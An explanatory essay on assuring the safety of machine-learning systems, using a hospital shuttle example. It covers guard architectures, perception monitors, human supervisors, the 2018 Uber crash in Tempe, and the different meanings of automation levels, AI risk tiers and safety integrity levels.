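Engineers cannot verify a car's perception as thoroughly as an aircraft's navigation, because nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) estimates how much this matters by weighting each verification and testing method in the main car software standard by how strongly the standard recommends it. By that measure, only about half the methods still apply without a specification, even if reviewers can read the model. If there is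 a specification but the model is unreadable, about a quarter of the verification methods and nearly all the testing methods still apply.

A guard can work with cruder perception than the planner needs. To predict a cyclist's path, the planner has to recognise her as a cyclist and perhaps detect where she is looking, but the guard can treat her as a solid object and keep a wide margin around her. The shuttle's lidar program and the automatic emergency brakes in many ordinary cars work this way.

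Crude guards miss many dangers. Bloomfield and Rushby cite American Automobile Association tests in which current emergency brakes were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions and completely ineffective against sideways collisions at junctions. They also mention a US study that needed 37 categories to classify 5.9 million accidents. An accident has many possible causes but very few last-second remedies, chiefly braking and swerving, so a simple guard may not need to understand the cause. It must still detect the danger, though, as the junction tests show.

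### Eight architectures

Bloomfield and Rushby compare eight ways to combine learned components with guards. In each, a learned perception system builds a local model and a learned action system uses it to drive. The "backup" is a conventional guard with its own simple sensing, and the "action guard" is a conventional program that checks the chosen actions against a local model.

| | What the design adds | Can engineers assure it? | Reason |
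|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | No | Safety depends entirely on the learned parts |
| 2 | A backup | Yes | The backup does not rely on learned perception |
| 3 | An action guard that shares the main local model | No | An error in the model misleads the guard too |
| 4 | A backup and the shared-model action guard | Yes | The backup carries the claim, and the action guard makes its interventions rarer |
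| 5 | An action guard with its own learned perception | No | Nobody can assure either local model |
| 6 | Different perception systems that build one common model, plus an action guard | Weakly | Diversity gives some support to the model |
| 7 | Design 6 and a backup | Yes | The backup carries the claim and should have to act less often than in design 4 |
| 8 | Design 7 with several specialised backups | Yes | A verified detector selects the backup that suits the conditions |

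The shuttle resembles design 4, with the lidar program as its backup and an output filter that blocks commands to drive into anything in the local model. If the hospital removed the lidar program to save money, the shuttle would be left with design 3 and no protection for a patient whom perception had missed.

In Design 5, a guard with its own sensors will often notice what the planner missed, so the design may look safer than this verdict suggests. Bloomfield and Rushby do not deny this, but they object that nobody can show how often it will happen, for the reasons that apply to every pair of layers with correlated failures. By "weak" assurance they mean, roughly, support for failure rates of around one in a thousand. The rate of fatal accidents in aircraft and cars needs to be around one in a billion, and a design can improve safety considerably without supporting a claim that strong.

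Every design with a "yes" in the table has a conventional backup, and the "yes" covers only the dangers that the backup can detect and prevent. Bloomfield and Rushby say that for a self-driving car even design 2 needs careful justification, because a conventional backup can form only a crude picture of the road.

Design 8 is meant to make the backups less crude by matching them to driving conditions. In heavy traffic, a forward radar with emergency braking might work best, while on a motorway a guard that looks further ahead and reduces speed would intervene more gently. The shuttle could use a short-range lidar guard in the courtyard and a longer-range one on the perimeter road, and choose between them based on its map position. That choice would then be safety-critical too, because if a positioning error selects the courtyard guard on the perimeter road, the shuttle may brake too late.

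### Detecting unfamiliar scenes

Another kind of guard looks for signs that the network may not handle an input reliably. An out-of-distribution detector measures how much an input differs from the training data. An uncertainty estimate measures how uncertain the network's output is, for example by training several networks and comparing their answers. If either score is too high, the shuttle slows down or stops. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Synergistic Simplex* that such methods can flag doubtful outputs but give no firm guarantee.

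The measured performance of these detectors depends heavily on how unfamiliar the scene is. OpenOOD, a public benchmark, includes a test with photographs from new categories that resemble the training categories. In its 2023 version, a standard baseline that relies on the network's own confidence rated a photograph from a new category as less familiar than one from a training category only about three times in four, compared with one in two for guessing. Detectors do much better on images that look nothing like the training data, but a patient under a blanket looks much like other things on a hospital road.

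The problem is worse when unfamiliar scenes are rare. Suppose 1 scene in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector flags 90 per cent of unfamiliar scenes and 5 per cent of ordinary ones. In 1,000 scenes it raises, on average, about 50 false alarms and 0.9 correct ones, so more than 98 per cent of its alarms are false. If the shuttle braked hard for each alarm, the hospital would soon switch the detector off. Slowing by a few kilometres per hour is a more realistic response.

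*Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) tests a monitor that checks a neural network's output against a written rule. Once the network has classified an object within 30 metres as a pedestrian, it must keep detecting that pedestrian with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90 per cent of frames. In 31 of 100 simulated scenes with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the network broke the safety requirement without any sign of trouble. The monitor caught 29 of these failures. In one, the network lost a pedestrian for 12 frames as the car drove into low sun, and the monitor reacted to the disappearance because it had been tracking that person.

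In both missed cases, the network had confidently labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang attribute this to a gap in the rule rather than a failure of the monitor, and propose another rule to cover it. But the new rule depends on whether the object is truly a pedestrian, which is known only in a simulator. The monitor would probably also miss the patient mislabelled as a trolley in the shuttle example. The 93.5 per cent detection rate on faults that the testers induced is therefore weak evidence that the monitor would catch the faults that matter most.

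Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a more ambitious form of monitoring, in which the perception system uses its local model to predict the next sensor readings. A large prediction error, or "surprise", triggers a slower, more thorough examination. If a car that the system has been tracking disappears, an undetected white lorry may be hiding it. The vehicle can then add a possible lorry to the model and drive more cautiously. They expect this to provide only modest assurance, but enough to reduce the demands on the backup.

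### Needless interventions and missing safe states

Yang and Wang's monitor raised no false alarm in 100 ordinary runs. They calculate that this result is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.6 per cent. If the shuttle made 40 trips a day and each trip resembled one run, that rate would mean more than 500 needless stops a year. The earlier estimate suggests that 99 a year could be enough to cancel the guard's benefit, and the experiment was far too small to rule that out.

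Needless interventions often occur when two sound components classify the same object differently. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, the main system of a car recognises a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. As the car gets closer, the backup detects an unclassified obstruction and brakes hard. A second guard that had detected the obstruction earlier could have changed lanes smoothly. Alternatively, the main system can avoid safe manoeuvres that are likely to trigger the backup. This makes the ride smoother, but its developers then have to know the backup's behaviour in detail, which makes it harder to keep the two designs different.

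All this assumes that the fallback can reach a safe state. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so its safe state has to be one in which it keeps flying. F3269 therefore distinguishes recovery functions that "fail safe" from those that "fail functional", which keep part of the service going. Its first worked example is a system that prevents an aircraft from flying into the ground. Such a system has to keep the aircraft under control throughout the recovery, which is much harder to verify than braking to a halt.

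The shuttle can usually reach a safe state by stopping at the kerb, but not while it is crossing the ambulance entrance. There the fallback needs a second behaviour, perhaps creeping forward at walking pace until the shuttle has cleared the entrance. This needs working steering and some perception, so it demands more of the guard than stopping does. The hospital could avoid the problem by letting the shuttle enter the crossing only when the lidar detects enough free space on the far side.

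### Synergistic Simplex

Bansal and colleagues tried to make a guard less disruptive without weakening its guarantee. They started from Perception Simplex, an earlier design for self-driving cars with a learned driving system and a conventional lidar guard. The guard's developers derived a condition under which it is certain to detect an object of height y at distance x:

y ≥ kx + b

The values of k and b depend on the lidar and the detection program. If k were 0.02 and b were 0.1 metres, the shuttle's guard would be guaranteed to detect a patient lying on the road, 25 centimetres high, only within 7.5 metres. The shuttle would have to travel at about 18 km/h or less to guarantee that it stops in time. Detection of a standing adult would be guaranteed from much further away.

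Perception Simplex can respond only by stopping, and it may stop for objects beside the vehicle's lane. Synergistic Simplex adds two-way communication between the guard and the learned system. When the guard finds a plan unsafe, it sends the learned system the constraint that the plan violated and requests a new plan. It brakes only if the new plan fails too. Every action the vehicle takes therefore either has passed the guard's check or is the guard's own safe action.

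The guard also uses the learned system's lane detection. It brakes for an obstacle in the vehicle's own lane, eases off the throttle for one in a neighbouring lane and ignores anything further away. Safety standards normally forbid a guard from relying on unverified information, but Bansal and colleagues argue that the guarantee against missed obstacles still holds if lane detection and obstacle detection do not depend on each other. They forbid the guard from using anything that obstacle detection depends on, because a single fault could then disable both the guard and obstacle detection.

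They tested the design in a simulator by making the learned system ignore a parked obstacle, running each design ten times in each scene. With the obstacle in its own lane, the learned system alone crashed every time. Neither guarded version crashed, but both stopped before the end of the route. With the obstacle in the next lane, no version crashed. All ten runs of the learned system alone reached the end, compared with one for Perception Simplex and seven for the version with lane information. Those seven took about 15 seconds on average, compared with 10.5 for the unguarded system. In a separate simulator that allowed replanning, 29 of 39 runs reached the end despite an obstacle in the lane.

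These are good results for a narrow problem. The guarantee assumes working sensors and obstacles that are stationary or moving away, so it would not cover the hospital's pedestrians. No experiment used both directions of communication together. The experiments also assumed correct lane detection, and without it the new design can be riskier than Perception Simplex. Suppose a lane fault by itself causes an accident in 20 per cent of cases, a missed obstacle does so in 50 per cent, and a lane fault misleads the guard in 50 per cent. When lane and obstacle detection both fail, the formulas of Bansal and colleagues give an accident risk of 60 per cent without a guard, 20 per cent with Perception Simplex and 40 per cent with the new design.

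Bansal and colleagues treat that double failure as outside the guarantee of either design, but it may not be rare. In their proof, "independent" means that neither function uses the other's output. In their test vehicle, both functions were part of a single learned model that processed the same camera and lidar data, so low sun or an unfamiliar road surface could cause errors in both at once.

### The human supervisor

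F3269 allows a person to act as the recovery function, and many operators of learned systems plan to rely on one. The hospital's remote supervisor is not an effective layer of defence for the patient behind the ambulance, because the shuttle reaches her in about a second. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, found that drivers in a simulator took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when the car asked them to and there was no emergency. Even in 1.9 seconds the shuttle travels more than ten metres, and the remote supervisor also has a radio delay and a narrower view.

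Those drivers received a prompt, but a supervisor who must notice danger without one also needs sustained attention, which people are bad at. Norman Mackworth tested this for the Royal Air Force, whose radar operators were missing submarines. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), he had people watch a pointer that moved round a dial in steps and report the occasional double step. They missed roughly one in six double steps during the first half-hour and about one in four after that. The shuttle's supervisor has an even duller task, since the planner fails to yield to somebody only once in ten years by the earlier estimate.

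People also defer to machines that are usually right. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave students a simulated flight task, some with an automated aid and some without. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those with only the instruments. Students with the aid also followed some of its wrong instructions, even though instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it. Students are not trained supervisors, but the result casts doubt on the assumption that a person and a machine together must do better than the person alone.

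A human supervisor can make an organisation less careful, because there is always someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this role a "moral crumple zone", because the human absorbs responsibility and protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

Supervisors are still useful. A person can recognise a fire drill with fifty patients in foil blankets, which may defeat every automatic guard on the shuttle, and can send help to a stalled vehicle. The hospital can give supervisors tasks that allow minutes instead of seconds to respond, keep their shifts short and stage occasional faults to measure how many they notice. If they miss a third of the staged faults, the analyst should use a failure probability of at least one in three for the supervisors.

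### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car, a modified Volvo driving itself at about 70 km/h, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) 2019 investigation report describes a car with several possible layers of protection that did almost nothing to prevent the crash.

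The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was more than 100 metres away, but the system kept changing its label for her. The NTSB found that with each change the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it repeatedly treated a person steadily crossing the road as a new object. The system's design also did not account for people crossing the road outside a pedestrian crossing.

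The system determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, but it did not brake immediately. Uber's engineers had built in a one-second delay, called action suppression, because false alarms had caused violent braking. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over. The car travelled about 19 metres in that second. By the time the delay ended, the system could no longer avoid the crash, and it was designed to use full emergency braking only when it could. Instead, it sounded a warning and began to slow the car gently 0.2 seconds before impact.

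The Volvo had a factory-fitted collision warning and automatic emergency brake. Uber disabled both whenever its own system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere and partly because the brakes could not prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the pedestrian moved. The factory system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product, but the results suggest that Uber had disabled the layer most likely to save the pedestrian.

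The remaining layer was the operator behind the wheel, who was supposed to watch the road. Her phone was streaming a television programme. She looked down about six seconds before impact, looked up about one second before it, and braked only after the car had hit Herzberg. Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one the previous autumn. It filmed its operators but rarely checked the recordings.

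The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight. Ranking the operator's failure above Uber's is open to question, because distraction is a predictable result of asking one person to watch a machine that seldom needs help, and Uber had made that person's attention the main protection against everything its software missed. Both decisions that weakened the automatic braking were made for sensible reasons, to avoid needless stops and conflicting commands, but neither replaced the protection it removed.

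Uber later abandoned action suppression, kept the Volvo's emergency brake active during automated driving and put a second person back in the car. In 2019 prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

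## What a level of safety can refer to

The car industry's scale of automation levels measures how much of the driving a machine does, not how safely it does it. Uber was developing its test car to drive with nobody at the wheel, which put it near the top of the scale. The factory-fitted emergency brake that Uber disabled counts as Level 0, although it was the layer most likely to have saved Elaine Herzberg.

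"Level", "class" and "tier" have at least eight meanings in discussions of safety. These meanings differ in what the level grades, what kind of thing has the level, and whether a higher level is better.

| Sense | What it grades | What has the level | What "higher" means | The shuttle's level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position in a defence in depth | When a safeguard acts in the course of an accident | A safeguard | It acts later, after more has gone wrong | Lidar program: level 3 of the five nuclear levels |
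| Required risk reduction | How rarely a safety function may fail | A safety function | It must fail less often | Lidar braking: 1 failure in 100 demands, in the earlier estimate |
| Rigour of development | How thoroughly a team must specify, review and test | The development of a component | More work and more evidence | Strict for the lidar program, light for the passengers' display |
| Tolerable risk | How much risk people accept under stated conditions | A decision by a society, regulator or affected group | They accept more harm | Perhaps one serious injury in 10,000 years |
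| Degree of automation | How much of the driving the machine does | A driving system | People have less to do | SAE Level 4 |
| Legal risk class | Which duties a law attaches to a use of AI | An AI system in its intended use | More duties, or a ban | Perception: probably high-risk in the EU |
| Danger tier | How much harm a model could enable | An AI model | A more dangerous model, which needs stronger safeguards | Perception network: below every tier |
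| General safety of a technology | How much care people need to use it without serious harm | A technology and the society around it | A safer technology | Level 2 of 4 for its operators |

The last row is the only one in which a higher level simply means that something is safer. Even a high level of required risk reduction is partly a sign of danger, because engineers demand it where a failure would do great harm.

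### Degree of automation

SAE International, an engineers' association, defines six levels of driving automation in its standard J3016:

- Level 0: a person does all the driving. The car may give warnings or intervene for a moment, as an emergency brake does.
- Level 1: the car either steers or controls its speed, and a person does the rest.
- Level 2: the car does both, but a person watches the road and must step in without being asked.
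- Level 3: the car does all the driving within its operational design domain, and a person must take over when it requests this.
- Level 4: the car does all the driving within its operational design domain, and reaches a safe state by itself if something goes wrong.
- Level 5: the car does the same on any road and in any conditions that a human driver could manage.

The shuttle is Level 4 because it can stop at the kerb without human help. The remote supervisor may order it to stop, but the design does not depend on that. If the engineers removed this fallback and relied on the supervisor to take over on request, the shuttle would drop to Level 3, even though passengers would notice no difference on an ordinary day.

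A vehicle at Level 4 is not necessarily safer than one at Level 2. If the hospital permanently puts an attendant on board with a brake pedal and the job of watching the road, the shuttle moves from Level 4 to Level 2 with the same software. The planner still fails to yield to 1 person in 100, but if the attendant brakes in time for half of those people, the shuttle is safer at Level 2 than it was at Level 4. If the attendant watches a phone instead, as the operator in Tempe did, the shuttle is no safer than before. If the managers then remove the lidar program because somebody is on board, it becomes more dangerous than it was at Level 4.

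The intuition has some merit, because Level 2 gives people a task they do badly and Level 4 takes it away from them. But Level 4 also removes whatever protection they provided, so the machine has to be much more reliable than at Level 2. Being classified as Level 4 means that a system needs this reliability, but isn't evidence that it has it. SAE assigns levels by what the manufacturer intends the system to do, so a prototype can be at Level 4 before anybody has measured how well it drives. Safety can also improve without changing the level. For example, halving the shuttle's speed limit would prevent many injuries, but the shuttle would still be at Level 4.

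### Legal risk class

The European Union's 2024 AI Act sets duties for AI systems mainly by their intended use. It bans some uses, such as social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment. The next level down is high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it serves a listed purpose, such as selecting job applicants or sorting emergency patients by urgency, or because it is, or is a safety component of, a product that needs outside approval under certain EU product laws, as many medical devices do. Some other systems, such as chatbots, are subject only to transparency duties, so that people know they are dealing with a machine. Most of the rest, such as spam filters, carry few or no specific duties. General-purpose models have separate rules.

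Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, check their data, keep logs, make human oversight possible and achieve suitable accuracy. These duties were due to apply from August 2026 for the listed purposes and from August 2027 for products. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

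The shuttle's perception system would probably be high-risk, because it is a safety component. The exact duties are harder to determine, because the Act leaves most of the detail for road vehicles to the law on vehicle approval, and a slow vehicle on private roads may come under other product rules. The hospital's language model shows more clearly that the risk class depends on the use. When the model answers passengers' questions, they need only be able to tell that it is a machine, but when the same model, with the same weights, sorts emergency patients, it is part of a high-risk system.

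### Crawford's four levels

Jason Crawford, who writes about technological progress, wanted a scale that would stop people from talking past each other about AI. Crawford (2023), in *What does it mean for AI to be “safe”?*, proposed four levels for any technology:

1. Nobody can use it safely, so societies generally ban it. His examples include the most destructive weapons and, arguably, the most dangerous pathogens.
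2. It is safe only if people use it very carefully, so societies generally restrict it to trained professionals, as with flying an airliner.
3. It is safe unless somebody uses it recklessly or maliciously. Anyone may use it, perhaps with a licence, as with driving a car.
4. It is so safe that nobody can cause serious harm with it, and it needs no special measures. Many household goods are at this level.

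One person may call AI safe because professionals can avoid its known pitfalls, while another calls it dangerous because a malicious user could do great harm with it. As Crawford points out, both are right if AI is at level 2 or 3, and they won't resolve their disagreement until they say which level they mean. Someone who believes that even the most carefully designed AI would kill everyone puts it at level 1, and should want development to stop.

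Crawford grades prescribing a drug at level 2 and taking it at level 3, so one technology can have several levels, depending on who does what with it. Operating the shuttle is level 2 because trained staff must maintain and supervise it, while riding in it is close to level 4. He also accepts that safety depends on the laws and culture around a technology rather than being inherent in it, and that accidents and deliberate misuse may need different scales. The second point matters more than he suggests, because a shuttle with excellent brakes and a badly protected radio link would be hard to misuse by accident and easy to misuse on purpose, and a single level from 1 to 4 can't express both.

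### Danger tiers and their model in biology

Crawford's scale and the AI companies' danger scales run in opposite directions, so an AI that Crawford would put at level 1 would be at the top of a company's scale. The companies' scales are based on biosafety levels, which US health authorities use for laboratories. Biologists grade microbes by danger, in risk groups 1 to 4, and laboratories by containment, in biosafety levels 1 to 4. A higher biosafety level means stricter containment, not a safer microbe. Students can handle harmless bacteria on an open bench at level 1, while staff at level 4 wear sealed suits with their own air supply to work on viruses such as Ebola.

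Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, loosely followed this system when it introduced its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) in 2023. At first an ASL could describe either a model or its safeguards, which was like using one number for both a virus and the laboratory that handles it. Anthropic corrected this in October 2024, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Since then "ASL" has meant a group of safeguards, while separate capability thresholds describe the abilities that require stronger safeguards. The ASL-3 safeguards include filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, rewards for outsiders who find ways past the filters, and security against theft of the model's weights.

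Anthropic's current products show this distinction. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a single underlying model offered under two names. Fable is open to all users and has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards in those areas, and organisations have to apply for access. The model is equally capable in both cases, so a customer cannot tell from its tier how well protected either product is.

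### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Until 2026, Anthropic's policy arranged safeguards in levels. If a model passed a capability threshold, Anthropic had to have the next level of safeguards in place, and the policy implied that it would otherwise pause. Version 3.0, of February 2026, removed this requirement and the implied promise to pause. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, points out that the ASL-3 safeguards remain. Anthropic now recommends that the whole industry adopt stronger security, enough to keep state-backed thieves from stealing a model's weights, but does not promise to provide it alone. It still promises to delay its most capable models when it has a clear lead over its competitors, until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk.

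Anthropic's main reason for the change was that a company that pauses alone may let less careful ones take the lead. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also admitted that the thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high either. Stronger models were available before longer laboratory trials finished. Another reason, Williams and Freund report, was that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause. They came to view the change more favourably, but they still worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

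"ASL" is still the name for the safeguards on existing models. For future abilities, the policy describes the argument a developer should be able to make about the risk. This is more flexible than a list of controls, but the tiers are harder for outsiders to check because companies may disagree about what counts as a strong argument.

### The most recent determinations

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework has two levels for each kind of danger it tracks. A model is High if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and Critical if it could open up unprecedented ones. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model needs them during development too. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. Two days later, it began releasing a version that refuses advanced cybersecurity requests.

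Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one covers helping people with basic technical training make known types of weapon. The higher one, CB-2, covers novel weapons, and a model reaches it if it can replace the rare experts that a well-funded team would otherwise need. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* reports that Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1 to be below CB-2. Anthropic reached the same judgement on Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi agrees with the judgement on Mythos 5.2 but complains that nobody knows what test result would have changed it.

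Another threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic counts it as met if, among other conditions, it observes or expects AI to double the rate of progress. If developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and make training three times as efficient, the overall gain is ninefold. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, and because the gains multiply, the year's gain would be 9 × 9 = 81-fold.

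On 9 November 2026 Anthropic published a system card, its report on a new model's abilities and risks, in which it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not met this threshold. The next day it told US financial regulators in a filing that the company had met it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that both statements can be true, because the filing relied on expectations about future models and on the company's overall pace. The level here applies to a research programme, not to any model a customer could buy.

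These judgements are also disputed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, an outside evaluator with access to confidential data, finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold in July, but agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low. According to Zinner, METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of the policy's threshold of 2. A difference that small can hardly separate a safe situation from a dangerous one, so the threshold is better understood as an alarm setting, like the temperature at which a reactor's limitation system reduces power.

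None of these tests measures how often a model detects a patient under a blanket. The shuttle's perception network is below every tier because it cannot design a toxin or break into a computer, but it may still be a poor basis for braking. Astra's Critical rating is not evidence for or against using Astra to brake the shuttle. The hospital should still care about the rating, because somebody might use such a model to attack the shuttle's radio link.

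### Three mistaken inferences

Certifying the guard to the highest level of rigour does not show that the whole shuttle is safe. If an outside body certified the lidar program to that level, the certificate would cover only one function, under certain assumptions about speed, road and sensors. The program could brake exactly as specified and still be too late for a patient who steps out five metres ahead. To conclude that the shuttle is safe, the hospital would also have to establish that the function covers every serious hazard, that its requirements are right and that no other part can defeat it. The certification assumes these premises, but a hazard analysis can support them.

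A low legal risk class is some evidence that a system has no safety function, since being a safety component is one of the ways into the high-risk class. But the shuttle's lidar program, which the shuttle's safety claim mostly depends on, probably has no class at all, because it follows rules that people wrote and so is probably not an AI system in the Act's sense. A class can also go out of date. If the hospital lets passengers tell the shuttle's chatbot that somebody has fallen, and connects the chatbot to the brakes, the chatbot then has a safety function, even if it is still documented as low-risk.

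Strict safeguards do not by themselves make a model fit for clinical use. Suppose the hospital's language model wrongly gives a low priority to 1 in 200 patients who need urgent care. Adding ASL-3 safeguards would make it harder for strangers to get help with a weapon or steal the weights, but would not change that error rate. The safeguards deal mainly with malicious use, which Habli would class as a matter of security, whereas misjudging a patient is an accident. They may even hinder care, for instance if a filter blocks a doctor's question about nerve-agent poisoning.

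To assess clinical risk, the hospital would need to know how the model behaves with its own patients and staff. Habli points out that developers of general-purpose models often deliberately avoid stating a context of use, and that their customers usually lack enough access to the model and its data to estimate the likelihood of harm. A manufacturer's advertising in the training data might lead to an unsafe recommendation about a medicine, and the hospital would have no way to trace the cause. Habli also doubts that doctors' past performance is always a suitable benchmark, because it may not apply to new situations.

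Better judgement might make a later version of a model both more useful in the clinic and more dangerous. In Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.2, teams of biologists used the model to plan difficult projects. In one of the two scenarios, 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have done the task in the 16 hours available without the model. But no plan has so far scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and thezvi quotes Anthropic's finding that the model showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". Poor judgement helps keep a model below CB-2, and it is also a reason not to let the model sort patients.

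### One scale or several

With so many scales, a seller can quote whichever sounds best, and a hospital manager may mistake "Level 4" for a mark of quality. A single scale for all sectors would make both problems less likely. It would also suit general-purpose models, which are used in many sectors, and give legislators a simple way to exempt harmless systems.

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) proposes a scale of risk tiers for AI. Tiers 0 to 3 depend on how many of three properties a system has to a high degree: autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system with none is in Tier 0 and needs no approval. A system with one needs a safety audit before deployment. If it has two, the developer must show a national authority that the risk of major harm is below a set limit. A system with all three needs a formal proof that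 it meets its specifications. Tier 4 depends on computing power alone and is prohibited until countries agree otherwise.

The shuttle has strong autonomy and, by the institute's own examples, no strong generality. It has strong intelligence only if it drives as well as an expert. A clumsy shuttle is therefore in Tier 1 and needs an audit, while an expert-level shuttle is in Tier 2 and also needs a proven numerical limit on its risk. The institute could fairly reply that the auditors would reject the clumsy shuttle, and that the tiers only measure how hard a system is to control. But then the tier doesn't help the hospital choose between the two shuttles.

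Tier 2 would also include OpenAI's o3, a language model from 2025, which cannot hit a pedestrian as an expert shuttle can. Because the two could cause such different harms, a rule covering both can hardly require more than a risk estimate.

Anthropic's experience suggests that a single scale of safety levels is difficult to maintain even for one company's models. In March 2025, Anthropic revised its policy and dropped a commitment to define the tests for each AI Safety Level (ASL) in advance, partly because dangerous abilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". A model can be much better at biology than at AI research, or the reverse. A scale that also has to cover brakes, laboratories and reactors is therefore unlikely to work.

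A common unit such as serious injuries per year would be more promising, because it compares results rather than labels. It would let the hospital compare the shuttle with a minibus, or with letting patients walk. But it requires estimates of failure rates, and nobody has a credible one for novel biological weapons. It also cannot replace an automation level or a legal class, which describe different things.

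The scales should therefore stay separate. A coarse common scale may still help a regulator decide which systems to examine first, provided nobody treats the result as a verdict on safety. Sellers can exploit separate scales only if buyers let them claim a level without naming the scale. If the hospital's tender asks for "level 3 safety", one bidder can honestly offer an emergency brake, another a shuttle that needs a person ready to take over, and a third a chatbot that refuses to discuss nerve gas.

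## Integrity levels and the risk reduction a function must deliver

To get comparable bids, the hospital would have to name a safety function in its tender, such as braking for a person in the shuttle's path, and state how often it may fail. Engineers do this with integrity levels. An integrity level limits how often a function may fail, and engineers can calculate that limit from a risk target. It also sets how rigorously a team must develop the function, using lists of methods agreed by committees of engineers. The limit and the methods are less closely linked than their shared label suggests.

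### From a risk target to a level

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has four Safety Integrity Levels (SILs). Each level limits the probability of dangerous failure on demand for a function needed no more than once a year, and the number of dangerous failures per hour for a function needed more often or continuously.

| Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
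|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The two columns agree for a function needed about once a year, because a year has 8,760 hours, or roughly 10,000.

Suppose the hospital will accept at most 0.00005 serious injuries a year from the shuttle hitting people who step into its path, half the original estimate. With ten such people a year and one serious injury in ten collisions, the requirement is

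10 × P(planner fails) × P(guard fails) × 1/10 ≤ 0.00005

If the planner fails 1 time in 100, the guard may fail in at most 1 in 200 demands (0.005), which is SIL 2. The guard in the original estimate, which failed 1 time in 100, is no longer good enough. Trusting the learned component less raises the level required of its guard. If the hospital instead assumes the planner fails 1 time in 10, the guard may fail in at most 1 in 2,000 demands (0.0005), which is SIL 3.

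IEC 61511, the version of the standard for chemical plants and refineries, sets a precedent for the more cautious figure. It limits the risk reduction credited to an ordinary control system to a factor of ten, unless its makers developed it as a safety system. Under that rule, the planner would be credited with a failure rate of 1 in 10, however well it did in trials.

Both results assume that the planner and guard fail independently and that the guard has room to stop the vehicle. If 1 in 5 of the people the planner misses step out too close for any brakes to stop in time, as in the earlier example, no guard can meet the target, whatever its integrity level.

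### Severity, exposure and controllability

Car makers seldom start from a target in injuries per year. ISO 26262, the car industry's version of IEC 61508, derives an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from three ratings of a hazardous event:

- Severity runs from S1 (light or moderate injuries) to S3 (survival uncertain).
- Exposure runs from E1 (the situation is very improbable) to E4 (highly probable).
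- Controllability runs from C1 (people can easily prevent the harm) to C3 (they can hardly prevent it or cannot do so at all).

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the standard's table of all 36 combinations. Adding the three digits gives the same results. A total of 10 means ASIL D (the highest level), 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Anything lower is QM ("quality management"), which means the ordinary quality process is enough. Unintended airbag deployment can be ASIL D, while the failure of both rear lights is ASIL A.

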